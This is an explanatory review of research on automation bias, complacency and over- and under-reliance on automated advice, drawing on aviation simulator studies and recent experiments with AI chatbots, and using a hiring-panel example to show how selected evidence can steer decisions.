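# Automation bias and the influence of selected evidence on decisions

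## What automation bias is and how an adviser can influence a decision

Automation bias occurs when people use an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information themselves. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying how pilots worked with cockpit computers, and the term has since spread to medicine, process control and military command. An adviser who supplies the evidence for a decision can also change the outcome without recommending anything, by choosing which facts the decision-maker sees and in what order. Researchers have studied this related problem separately. Much of today's software both recommends decisions and supplies the evidence for them.

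Suppose a panel of four people has one afternoon to fill a post from sixty applications. A program gives them a ranked list of all sixty candidates, with a half-page summary of each. The list works as a recommendation. Panel members open the top candidate's file first and read it as the likely winner's, and they may never open the file of the candidate ranked 23rd.

Even without the ranking, the summaries can influence the panel's choice by what they leave out. One includes a candidate's prize but omits that she has never managed anyone, although the post requires management experience. Another includes a candidate's employment gap but omits his prize. Although every sentence is accurate, the panel can read all sixty summaries carefully, argue honestly, and still choose someone whom the full files would have ruled out. A member who distrusts rankings can refuse to look at one, but she cannot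 correct for a fact she does not know is missing. People often fail even to allow for the possibility that facts are missing, and treat a selected set as if it were complete, which researchers call selection neglect.

The program in this example is an advisory system, meaning any automated tool that gives a decision-maker warnings, recommendations, rankings, summaries or evidence. Steering means moving a decision toward an option by recommendation, selection, order or argument, whether or not anyone intends it. The program may steer the panel toward the prizewinner even if nobody designed its summaries to do so.

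### Automation bias, its two errors, and complacency

Most later work repeats a definition from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, applies the term to errors that result from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a rule of thumb, such as "if the computer shows no warning, all is well". Later writers usually use the term for the tendency to rely on cues in this way, not for the errors. The difference matters because experimenters can count errors directly but have to infer that someone relied on a cue instead of looking for information.

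Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a hiring program that should mark applicants without a required licence fails to mark one, and the panel hires him without checking. People make a commission error when they act on wrong automated advice even though other available information contradicts it. For example, the program marks an applicant as unlicensed, and the panel rejects her even though her certificate is in the file.

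Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on five experiments, counts it as a commission error both when people follow a directive without verifying it and when they follow it despite contrary indications from other sources. Putting the certificate on the first page of the file might help a panel member who never opened the file, but it would do little for one who saw the certificate and trusted the computer instead.

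Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. It is a way of monitoring, so it can go on for years without producing an error if the system happens to be right. How much checking is enough depends on the effort a check takes and the harm a missed fault would do, as well as on the failure rate, so rarely checking a very reliable system may be sensible. Some researchers treat complacency and automation bias as separate subjects, but Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argued that they are overlapping manifestations of the same phenomena, with attention central to both. That account fits omission errors well, since someone who misses an unflagged problem has usually stopped looking, but it fits less obviously when a person looks at contrary evidence and discounts it.

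### Misuse and disuse

Relying too much on automation is only half of what can go wrong. Parasuraman and Riley, in a widely used classification from the 1990s, distinguished misuse, which is overreliance that leads to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions, from disuse, the neglect or underutilisation of automation that would have helped. (They added a further category, abuse, for designers and managers who automate a function without regard for what happens to the people working with it. Abuse in this sense tends to produce both of the others.)

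Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe one case of relying too much on automation and one of relying on it too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, summarised earlier research as finding that operators often make both mistakes.

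Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. In 1,000 checks it will sound about eleven times, and ten of those alarms will be false. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm is responding to real experience, and will probably ignore the one that is correct too. The designer can raise the threshold so that the alarm sounds less often, but then it will miss some faults, and each missed fault is an opportunity for an omission error. No threshold removes both problems unless the detector itself improves.

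Misuse and disuse describe how people treat a system over time. For a single decision, the corresponding terms are over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). The same person can do both with the same tool. An intervention that makes people more suspicious of all advice will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

### Four stages at which software can take part

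Automation ranges from a light on a dashboard to a program that places orders by itself. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides a task into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting. Software can do a little or a lot of each. Four familiar advisory systems fit this framework roughly as follows.

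| Advisory system | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Selecting a decision | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning light | Reads a sensor | Compares the reading with a limit | Leaves this to the person | Leaves this to the person |
| Risk score | Draws on stored records | Combines them into one estimate | Only if a cut-off turns the score into a yes or no | Leaves this to the person |
| Search ranking | Selects and orders the documents that a person is likely to read | Estimates relevance | Leaves this to the person | Leaves this to the person |
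| Chat assistant | Searches and quotes | Summarises and compares | Recommends, if asked and sometimes if not | Sends the message or makes the booking, where it has access |

The boundaries between the four stages are not sharp. If an airline trains its crews to shut down an engine whenever a certain light comes on, the light is in practice a recommendation. A chat assistant is hard to classify because it can move through all four stages in one conversation, in the same style throughout, with no sign of where it stopped retrieving information and began giving advice.

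How early the software enters the decision matters most. If it recommends a decision, the person may still have the raw information and can check the advice against it. But when the software gathers the information, the person may never see the item that would expose a mistake. The standard definition of a commission error fits this case poorly, because it requires that available information contradict the advice. If the hiring program recommends a candidate and its summaries leave out everything against her, a panel with no other documents has nothing that contradicts the recommendation, so its bad choice is not a commission error. Research on automation bias developed around operators who had other instruments to check, and is less informative about people who get all their information from the adviser.

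### From control rooms to chat assistants

The central worry about automation bias predates the term. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from the flight deck. It describes how a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks that are too hard to automate. In practice, the operator watches the automatic system and takes over when it fails.

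Bainbridge objected that people are bad at this kind of monitoring. Citing earlier vigilance studies, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can maintain effective visual attention to a source where very little happens for only about half an hour. An alarm can be used instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken, and operators will not check it effectively after it has worked for a long time. Requiring them to keep a written log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

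Taking over from an automated system is also difficult. Skills fade without practice, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Bainbridge observed that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly takes over from a machine has no time to do this. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem can no longer be controlled. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators so rarely have to step in.

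Bainbridge also argued that a person asked to check a computer's decisions has "an impossible task". A company installs the computer because it can take more factors into account, and apply its criteria more exactly, than a person can. The checker can at best judge whether a decision looks acceptable, and when the two disagree, it is unclear whose judgment should prevail. She cited a 1980 experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators kept making the decisions themselves and had to check the computer on top of their other work.

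Her paper is an argument with supporting examples, and not all of it applies to a hiring panel. The panel isn't monitoring a dial that rarely changes, so the half-hour limit has little relevance. But the difficulty of checking an adviser that has processed more material than the checker applies fully.

Aviation authorities had promoted automation as a solution to human error, and by the 1990s cockpit computers were calculating fuel-efficient routes, navigating and detecting faults. Working with NASA, Skitka and Mosier tested whether automation was creating new kinds of error, using simulated flights with students and professional pilots.

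Automation bias has since become a concern in AI policy. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system and warns that it can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. The paper challenges the assurance that a system is safe because a "human in the loop" reviews its output before anything happens. A reviewer who mostly agrees by habit provides less protection than this assurance suggests.

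The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research written with guidance from over 100 experts, lists "risks to human autonomy" among the systemic risks of AI, beside effects on the labour market, and covers influence and manipulation separately, under malicious use. This division is reasonable for policy, but steering a person's decision belongs in both categories, since a summary can influence a decision just as much by accident as by design. The report puts the number of people who use leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more. It also describes the abilities of these systems as "jagged", because they succeed at some hard tasks and fail at some simpler ones. This makes it harder for users to decide how closely to check a system's work. Good work on a difficult problem is fair evidence that a human colleague can handle an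 easy one, but it is weaker evidence for a jagged system, and the user may have little else to go on.

### When a wrong decision is evidence of bias

Someone who makes a bad decision after receiving bad advice might have made the same mistake without it, so the decision alone does not show automation bias. If 30 panels in 100 choose an unsuitable candidate whom the software ranked first, and 25 in 100 choose the same candidate without any ranking, then the ranking accounts for about five of the 30 bad choices.

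Even where the advice did cause the mistake, following it may have been the right policy. Suppose an adviser is right 90% of the time on a choice between two options, a person is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases they will disagree in 300, and the adviser will be right in 225 of those and the person in 75. If she cannot tell which are which, her best policy is to follow the adviser every time, which cuts her errors from 250 to 100. In 75 of those 100 errors she will have abandoned a correct answer, and an observer who saw only those 75 cases would conclude that she trusted the adviser far too much.

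The example assumes that she can't tell the cases apart, but often she can. If the certificate is in the file and takes ten seconds to find, the adviser's average accuracy is a poor reason to ignore the certificate. Calling a decision biased therefore requires evidence that better information was available, that the person had reason to trust it, and that using it was worth the effort. Skitka addressed part of this by telling participants that their other instruments were always accurate but the automated aid was not. Participants who then followed the aid over the instruments could not justify the choice by accuracy, though they might still say that they were busy with the rest of the task.

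The basic experiment randomly assigns people to work with or without the advisory system, on the same cases and with the same other information. Skitka made this comparison for omission errors in a simulated flight task, where the aided group missed more of the events that the aid failed to report but did better over the session as a whole. A fair account should include both results, because a tool can cause a new kind of error and still be worth having. A study should therefore include correct advice as well as wrong advice. If all the advice were wrong, people who ignored all of it would score well, and the study could not distinguish good judgment from distrust.

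Skitka reported no unaided baseline for commission errors, reasoning that such errors are logically possible only when there is an aid to follow. Obeying an aid does require one, but people without an aid can still take the same wrong action. An experimenter can count how often they press the same wrong button, or reject the same qualified applicant, on the same evidence. Without that baseline, the count of commission errors includes some mistakes that people would have made anyway.

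Researchers can also record which files or gauges people opened, which shows whether people failed to look or looked and discounted what they found. To test whether people defer to advice because it is automated, researchers must give some participants identical advice under a human colleague's name. Otherwise, the result may only show that people listen to advice.

Measuring the effect of selected evidence requires a different control, because there may be no wrong recommendation to count. For the hiring panel, the natural design tests both routes in one experiment. Some panels get the complete files and others get the summaries, and half of each group also sees the ranking. Among panels that don't see the ranking, comparing the decisions of those given files with those given summaries estimates the combined effect of selecting and shortening the evidence. Separating the two effects would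 require a second set of summaries, equally short but with different facts left out. To test the effect of order, the experimenter changes only the sequence and keeps the wording the same.

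## Missed problems: how automated monitoring changes what people check

Suppose the hiring panel's program marks every applicant who lacks a required licence, and a clerk must confirm that the unmarked applicants have one. In the first week she opens every certificate. All of them are in order, and checking them takes time from arranging interviews. By the second month she opens only a few, and later none. When the program eventually fails to mark an applicant without a licence, his file looks like the hundreds before it, so she does not open his certificate and misses the error.

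This can happen even if the clerk is not lazy and does not think highly of computers. A person can attend closely to only a few things at once, so checking a source that has raised no alarm takes attention away from something else. The alarm also makes checking less useful, because it has already flagged most of what she would find. She comes to assume that all is well when the alarm is silent, although it is also silent when it misses a fault. She learns nothing from the missed fault because she does not see it. If the harm surfaces months later in another department, the program will still never have failed in her own experience.

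### Eighty students and an imperfect aid

The most direct evidence comes from a simulated flight experiment that Skitka described to NASA and published in 1999 with Mosier and Mark Burdick. Half of the 80 students had an automated aid. All of them used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target, a continuous task that needed the most attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if the student didn't respond. Each student flew eight flights of a little over eight minutes each, with a total of 100 such events across the eight flights.

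For the aided group, a panel on the same screen announced events and recommended a response. It handled 88 events correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six. Skitka warned these participants that the panel could fail in both ways. According to Aviation Today's report on the published paper, the researchers told both groups that the ordinary instruments were 100% reliable.

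Aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events (41%), and unaided students missed 0.18 (3%). Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Only one followed none, and 23% followed all six. Skitka's discussion at one point gives 65% as the aided group's accuracy on the silent events, but her average for missed events implies 59%.

The mean numbers of correct responses show where the aid helped and where it hurt.

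| What the aid did | Events | Unaided group | Aided group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 5.82 | 3.56 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | about 6 (by subtraction) | 2.08 |
| All events | 100 | 83.68 | 88.67 |

Students with the aid handled about eleven more events correctly than unaided students where the aid worked, and about six fewer where it failed. Their total of 88.67 was almost exactly the 88 they would have scored by always obeying the aid. They could have corrected all twelve of its failures by glancing at the instruments, so they added very little to what the aid would have achieved alone.

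The unaided students' scores on the two sets of six events seem too high, given that the same students scored 82% on the other 88. Scoring probably explains much of this. Any button press, right or wrong, counted as noticing a silent event, and students who received no instructions could not follow a wrong one. The 3% is therefore a poor measure of how well people monitor without help, but the comparison on silent events is still fair because Skitka applied the same rule to both groups of students.

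The aided students relied on the aid for much of their monitoring even though they underestimated how many events it announced. It announced 94%, and they afterwards estimated about 81%, so overestimating its reliability doesn't explain the misses. The aided and unaided groups did not differ significantly on the joystick task, so any attention the aid saved had no measurable benefit there. Both groups also found the session equally difficult and reported equal effort. Students who missed more events agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map, which is closer to dividing the work with the aid than to believing it was accurate.

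Skitka again found frequent errors in a further experiment with 144 students, all of whom used an automated aid. On average, the students made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of six possible errors of each type. Neither a second crew member nor training reduced the omissions.

### What pilots did, and what they remembered

Students working for course credit may monitor less carefully than professional pilots. The study that supplied the usual definition of automation bias, by Mosier and colleagues, tested professional pilots in simulated flights in a "glass cockpit", where computer displays replace most of the dials. During the flights, the automation did not report some failures and reported some events incorrectly.

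Aviation Today describes one such event from this programme of research, on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the researchers reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. In flight, the crew-alerting display falsely indicated an engine fire, and virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire within hours of doing so, the same pilots answered that this message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

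Some pilots seem not to have known that they had broken procedure. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing how they had reached their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. A pilot may have filled in the missing cue afterwards to make sense of what he had done, or he may have believed during the flight that he had seen it, and his account after landing can't establish which. Either way, an operator who is asked whether he checked the other instruments may sincerely but wrongly say yes, and his false memory will tend to match what the procedure required. Interviews are therefore weak evidence of how much checking operators do.

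The researchers also tried to make some pilots more careful by holding them accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever condition they were in, did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors. Because this comparison came after the fact, it doesn't show that feeling accountable improved their performance. Careful people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, or pilots who had just flown well may have been readier to describe themselves as accountable.

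### Steady reliability and competing tasks

If people check less because an alarm's past silences were harmless, they should keep checking when its record is patchier. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this with 40 people in four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, for some participants, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

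After about 20 minutes, participants whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than participants whose routine varied in reliability. Operators have more reason to keep checking a routine when its reliability changes. This finding is hard to apply, because designers normally want their systems to perform consistently, and they would need very strong evidence that the extra vigilance outweighed the extra failures before deliberately making a good monitor erratic.

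The same researchers also gave people the monitoring job with nothing else to do. People then detected problems very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference, so boredom cannot be the main explanation of the earlier result. People neglect the automated task when they have to watch and handle other tasks at the same time, as they do in most workplaces, including the clerk's.

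Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias both arise because people shift their attention from what the machine handles to what it doesn't. An operator can then miss a fault the machine didn't flag, or follow a wrong instruction without checking it.

Skitka ran a scenario study to test whether people also make commission errors because they discount contrary evidence they have seen. She asked 70 students to imagine a bang, smoke and poor handling on an airliner. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, while the gauges showed engine 1 normal and engine 2 failing. Each student made 18 choices, which varied in the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and in whether an airport was near or far away. If people discount instruments in favour of computers, the students should have leaned toward shutting down engine 1. On average,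 they favoured neither engine. They mostly followed whichever source had the higher stated reliability, and split about evenly when the two were equal.

Skitka concluded that commission errors in the flight task came from failing to check. That is reasonable, but the students had no joystick to manage and, unlike pilots in a cockpit, could see how reliable both sources were as they chose. The average also hid differences between students, since one cluster tended to favour the computer and another the gauges. People who weigh a conflict sensibly on paper might still discount a gauge when the computer's message is flashing and they have seconds to act.

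### Acting on an alarm and relying on its silence

Compliance with an alarm means acting when it sounds, and reliance means doing nothing while it is silent. This sense of "reliance" is narrower than the one in "over-reliance", which covers accepting any wrong advice. With a smoke detector, leaving the building when it goes off is compliance, and staying at your desk when it doesn't is reliance. One can increase while the other decreases, so asking only whether people "trust the alarm" misses much of how they respond to it.

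Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*, describe the expected effect of each kind of alarm error. False alarms reduce compliance (the "cry wolf" effect). Misses reduce reliance, because the operator learns that a fault can occur without an alarm and goes back to watching the raw data. Designers usually set alarms to sound easily, on the assumption that a miss is worse than a false alarm, and in some air traffic control systems well over half of the alarms may be false. An alarm set this way can make its operator slow to respond when it sounds and so relaxed when it is silent that a rare miss goes unnoticed.

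An alert that gives more false alarms may still be better than one that misses more problems. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots perform a tracking task while watching a small traffic display for possible collisions, with an alert that was right about 75% of the time. In one experiment, the alert's misses and false alarms were equally common. In another, it gave four false alarms for every miss. Pilots complied less with the second alert, but they tracked better and judged conflicts more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that miss-prone alerts do enough harm to justify some extra false alarms. Because each experiment used a different set of pilots, differences between the two groups could account for part of the result.

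Misses and false alarms affect people differently even when both are equally noticeable, although false alarms are normally loud and misses are easy to overlook. *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors in a simulated drone collision avoidance task* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) made the two kinds of error equally noticeable. Its 68 participants monitored drones with a collision-avoidance aid prone either to misses or to false alarms. Compliance was higher with the miss-prone aid, and reliance was higher with the false-alarm-prone aid.

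Both kinds of unreliable aid lowered participants' ratings of trust by similar amounts, although they changed behaviour in opposite ways. Yamani (2025), a co-author, presented the team's analysis in a talk titled *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust in Highly Automated AAM Environments* (AAM is advanced air mobility, the planned use of highly automated aircraft for short-range transport). Trust accounted for part of the effect of errors on compliance but not for their effect on reliance. If that holds elsewhere, people's trust ratings will be a poor guide to whether they check a system when it gives no alert. Skitka's finding that students missed events even though they underrated their aid is consistent with this.

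Two features of the drone experiment limit what it can show about missed problems. First, Yamani defines reliance as agreeing with the aid when it gives no signal. This includes people who look carefully and find nothing, so people with a high reliance rate may still have checked often. Second, the imperfect aids were wrong about 30% of the time, which Yamani calls unrealistically high. Complacency matters most with systems that fail far less often and may not fail once in a session of ordinary length.

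### When a check is worth its cost

Some of this reduced checking may be sensible, with an occasional missed fault as the price of a good policy. A simple rule can test that defence. Let *c* be the cost of a check, *p* the probability that an unflagged case hides a fault, and *L* the loss that finding the fault would prevent. A check pays when

*c* < *p* × *L*.

(The rule assumes that a check always finds the fault. If it finds only half of them, halve the right-hand side.)

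If 50 in every 1,000 applicants lack the licence, and the program marks 47 of them and nobody else, then three of the 953 unmarked applicants are unlicensed, so *p* is about 0.3%. Opening a certificate costs £1 of the clerk's time, and appointing an unlicensed person costs the organisation £20,000. Checking the candidate whom the panel is about to appoint therefore saves about £63 on average. For one of sixty applicants who are equally likely to get the job, the expected saving is a sixtieth of that, or about £1.05. Opening all sixty certificates roughly breaks even, so the clerk could reasonably stop doing that, but she should still have opened the certificate of the candidate about to be appointed.

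The same reasoning partly defends Skitka's students. The session lasted about 4,000 seconds. Suppose a student glances at the instruments every ten seconds and every event lasts as long as a gauge event. Without an aid, 400 glances would catch 100 events, or one for every four glances. With the aid announcing most events, the same glances would catch only the six unannounced ones, or about one for every 67 glances. The aid cut the number of events caught per glance by a factor of about 17, and a student who kept looking as often would be ignoring that change.

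The other results weaken this defence. If students skipped checks to do something more valuable, they should have done that other task better, but their tracking was no better. They also later estimated that the aid missed about 19% of events, three times the true rate, which gave them more reason to check than an accurate estimate would have. Following wrong instructions is even harder to defend. About one prompt in 16 was wrong, so a glance after a prompt was about four times as likely to catch an error as a glance during silence, and the student already knew which gauge to look at. Yet students followed the wrong instructions about two times in three.

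In the students' defense, *L* was close to zero. Missing an event only slightly lowered their score, so almost no check was worth making. This is a reason not to apply the experiment's percentages to a real cockpit. It is a weaker defense of the pilots, who themselves said that shutting down an engine on the basis of one message was the riskier course, although they also knew they were in a simulator.

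Outside the laboratory, the person who spends *c* on checking is often not the one who suffers the loss *L* when a problem is missed. The clerk spends the minute it takes to check, but if she misses an unlicensed employee, that employee's patients or passengers bear most of the harm. It can therefore be rational for her to stop checking even when others would be better off if she continued.

She also has to know *p*, and she can learn it only by checking. Suppose that after an update the program misses 60% of unlicensed applicants instead of 6%. It now marks fewer applicants, which she might easily take to mean that fewer are unlicensed. Among the unmarked, about 3% are now unlicensed, ten times the earlier share. If she opens none of their certificates, she will go on using the old figure. Opening a hundred at random would cost her £100 and would probably turn up about three unlicensed applicants,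 where before the update it would usually have turned up none.

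## Wrong advice: how people combine a recommendation with their own judgment

When the hiring program scores an applicant, a panel member who has read his file can keep her own judgment, adopt the program's score, or settle somewhere in between. The best choice depends on how accurate each one is and how much they are based on the same evidence. Researchers have found that people give advice too much weight in some cases and too little in others, sometimes within the same set of answers.

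### Weight of advice

For numerical judgments, researchers record a first estimate, show the person the advice, and record a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first).

Suppose the panel member gives the applicant 60 points out of 100, sees that the program gave him 80, and changes her score to 65. She has moved 5 of the 20 points between her score and the program's, so her weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the program, 1 means she copied its score, and 0.5 means she took the average of the two scores.

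People usually give other people's advice less weight than it deserves. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) cites earlier research in which people moved only about a third of the way toward an adviser's estimate, although averaging it with their own would have been more accurate.

An average weight of a third may not match how any member of the panel used the advice. The average is the same whether a third of the panel copies the program and everyone else ignores it, or every member moves a third of the way toward its answer. The measure is also undefined when the advice equals a person's first estimate. Such advice gives her no reason to change her number, but it may make her much surer of it.

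### How much weight advice deserves

Let σ₁ be the typical size (standard deviation) of the person's errors, σ₂ the typical size of the adviser's, and ρ the correlation between them. Assume that neither tends to guess too high or too low. If the person gives the advice a weight of *w*, the variance of her final error is

(1 − *w*)²σ₁² + *w*²σ₂² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρσ₁σ₂,

which is smallest when

*w* = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

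When a person and her adviser are equally accurate, the best weight to give the advice is one half. If their errors are independent and she moves only a third of the way toward the advice, her typical error is only about 5% larger than if she had averaged the two estimates.

The same habit loses far more accuracy when the adviser is better than she is. If her typical error is 10 points, the program's is 5, and the errors are independent, the best weight on the program's advice is 0.8, which leaves a typical error of about 4.5 points. Moving a third of the way toward the advice leaves 6.9, which is worse than the 5 she would get by copying the program.

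Correlation also changes the best weight. If ρ is 0.5 in this example, the best weight on the program's score is exactly 1, so the panel member can't improve on that score by adding her own estimate. She may know a good deal about the applicant, but the program's score already reflects enough of what she knows that including her estimate would only add noise.

In practice she knows none of these three quantities precisely. The formula also fails if the program favours some kinds of applicant, because averaging her score with the program's keeps half of the program's bias.

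### When agreement adds little evidence

Suppose half of all applicants can do the job, and the panel member and the program each put this applicant's chance at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If their estimates are based on separate evidence, she should multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, which makes her 94% sure. If both are based on the same reference letter, she should stay at 80%. Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect.

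Double-counting can also reverse a decision. Suppose the reference letter is worth three points in the applicant's favour and two poor work samples each count two points against him. The total is minus one, so the panel member would reject him. A program that has read only the letter then recommends him. If she adds its three points to her own total, she gets plus two and hires him, although she has learned nothing new.

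The problem drew press attention after the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced new research on it on 30 November 2026. Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026) quoted Amine Bennouna, a co-author of the research, who compared an AI that repeats a person's own thinking to an echo chamber. The underlying paper, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), builds on a framework that many of the same researchers published in February. That earlier paper, *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), showed that AI help makes decisions worse exactly when the harm from misusing the AI's information exceeds the value of what is new in it.

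In the later model, a person and an AI each have a set of clues about a yes-or-no question, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Someone who neglects the overlap adds the AI's evidence to her own as if all of it were new. If she trusts the AI fully, its help can make her less accurate once the overlap exceeds 50%. At 90% overlap, it makes her less accurate if the AI has less than 80% as much evidence as she does.

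The loss of accuracy in this model is modest. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone, and who trusts the AI fully, never falls below about 78.6%, even with the worst combination of overlap and AI ability. Her confidence can be off by much more, as in the example where it rises from 80% to 94%.

Kong and colleagues then applied the model to ChatBench, an existing experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker answered alone, saw a response from either GPT-4o or a smaller language model, Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. In the 2,199 pairs of answers the researchers analysed, accuracy rose from 61% to 82%.

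The workers' main mistake was to underuse the AI. They gave its information only about a quarter of the weight that an ideal reasoner would have. With GPT-4o they reached 85% accuracy, but GPT-4o alone would have reached 88%. When GPT-4o's answer differed from a worker's first answer, the worker switched to it about 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of these disagreements and did 2.6 percentage points better than the workers. With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, who could read the model's reasoning and sometimes see that it was bad.

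Correlation neglect could do little harm in this experiment, because the estimated overlap in evidence was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. The researchers could also rule out that workers ignored the overlap completely. The echo chamber is therefore a sound theoretical warning, but this experiment doesn't show that it is common. The warning has more force when a panel member and a program read the same file, because they probably share far more than 13% of their evidence. Nikhil Agarwal and co-authors found that radiologists made both errors, underweighting the AI's information and ignoring its correlation with their own.

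### Rates of over-reliance and under-reliance

Much advice is a plain yes or no, which a person can accept or reject but not average with their own judgment. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that people accept, and the under-reliance rate is the share of correct recommendations that they reject. Good overall results can hide a high over-reliance rate. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that a person who accepts everything from a very accurate system will perform well without being able to tell its good advice from its bad.

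The two rates determine how accurate an adviser has to be before it helps. Suppose a panel member who is right 60% of the time alone follows correct advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. Her under-reliance rate is 7% and her over-reliance rate is 80%. If the adviser is right in a share *a* of cases and there are only two options, her accuracy with advice is

0.93*a* + 0.20(1 − *a*).

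This exceeds 60% once *a* is above about 55%. If she copied every recommendation, she would need an adviser that was right more than 60% of the time, so her slight ability to spot wrong advice lowers the accuracy she needs from the adviser by only about five points. With an adviser that is right 90% of the time, she would score about 86%, far above the 60% she scores alone but below the 90% she would score by copying.

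The calculation assumes that she sees advice on every case and that her two rates stay the same however accurate the adviser is. It also assumes that rejecting wrong advice always leaves her with the right answer, which is true only when there are two options. If she is right in 60% of the cases where she rejects wrong advice, the adviser must be right about 59% of the time.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 participants answered reasoning questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions tend to suggest a quick but wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. They consulted it on more than half of the questions. Compared with people who had no chatbot, they were 25 percentage points more accurate when it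 was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong.

If those two effects held at any level of reliability, the chatbot would have helped as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time. This threshold is lower than the 55% in the hiring example, probably because the questions were hard for people working alone, so they had fewer right answers for wrong advice to change. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, according to the news report *research finds ai users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to llms* (2026), so participants with access to it should still have gained about five points on average.

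Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They acknowledge that it is not inherently irrational, and the average gain supports this. More troubling, using the chatbot raised people's confidence even when they then answered incorrectly. Payment and feedback on each question improved performance but did not remove the losses from faulty advice.

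### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

A panel can also decline to decide until it knows more. Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments, with 3,132 people in total, to test how AI advice affects that choice. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer.

The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong. The results therefore show how people respond to bad advice, not how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. The researchers also tried three stronger models, which all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others.

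In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also varied whether accuracy affected pay. Participants with money at stake earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
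|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional advice (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Optional advice, reminder of the stakes at each question (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice shown automatically (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

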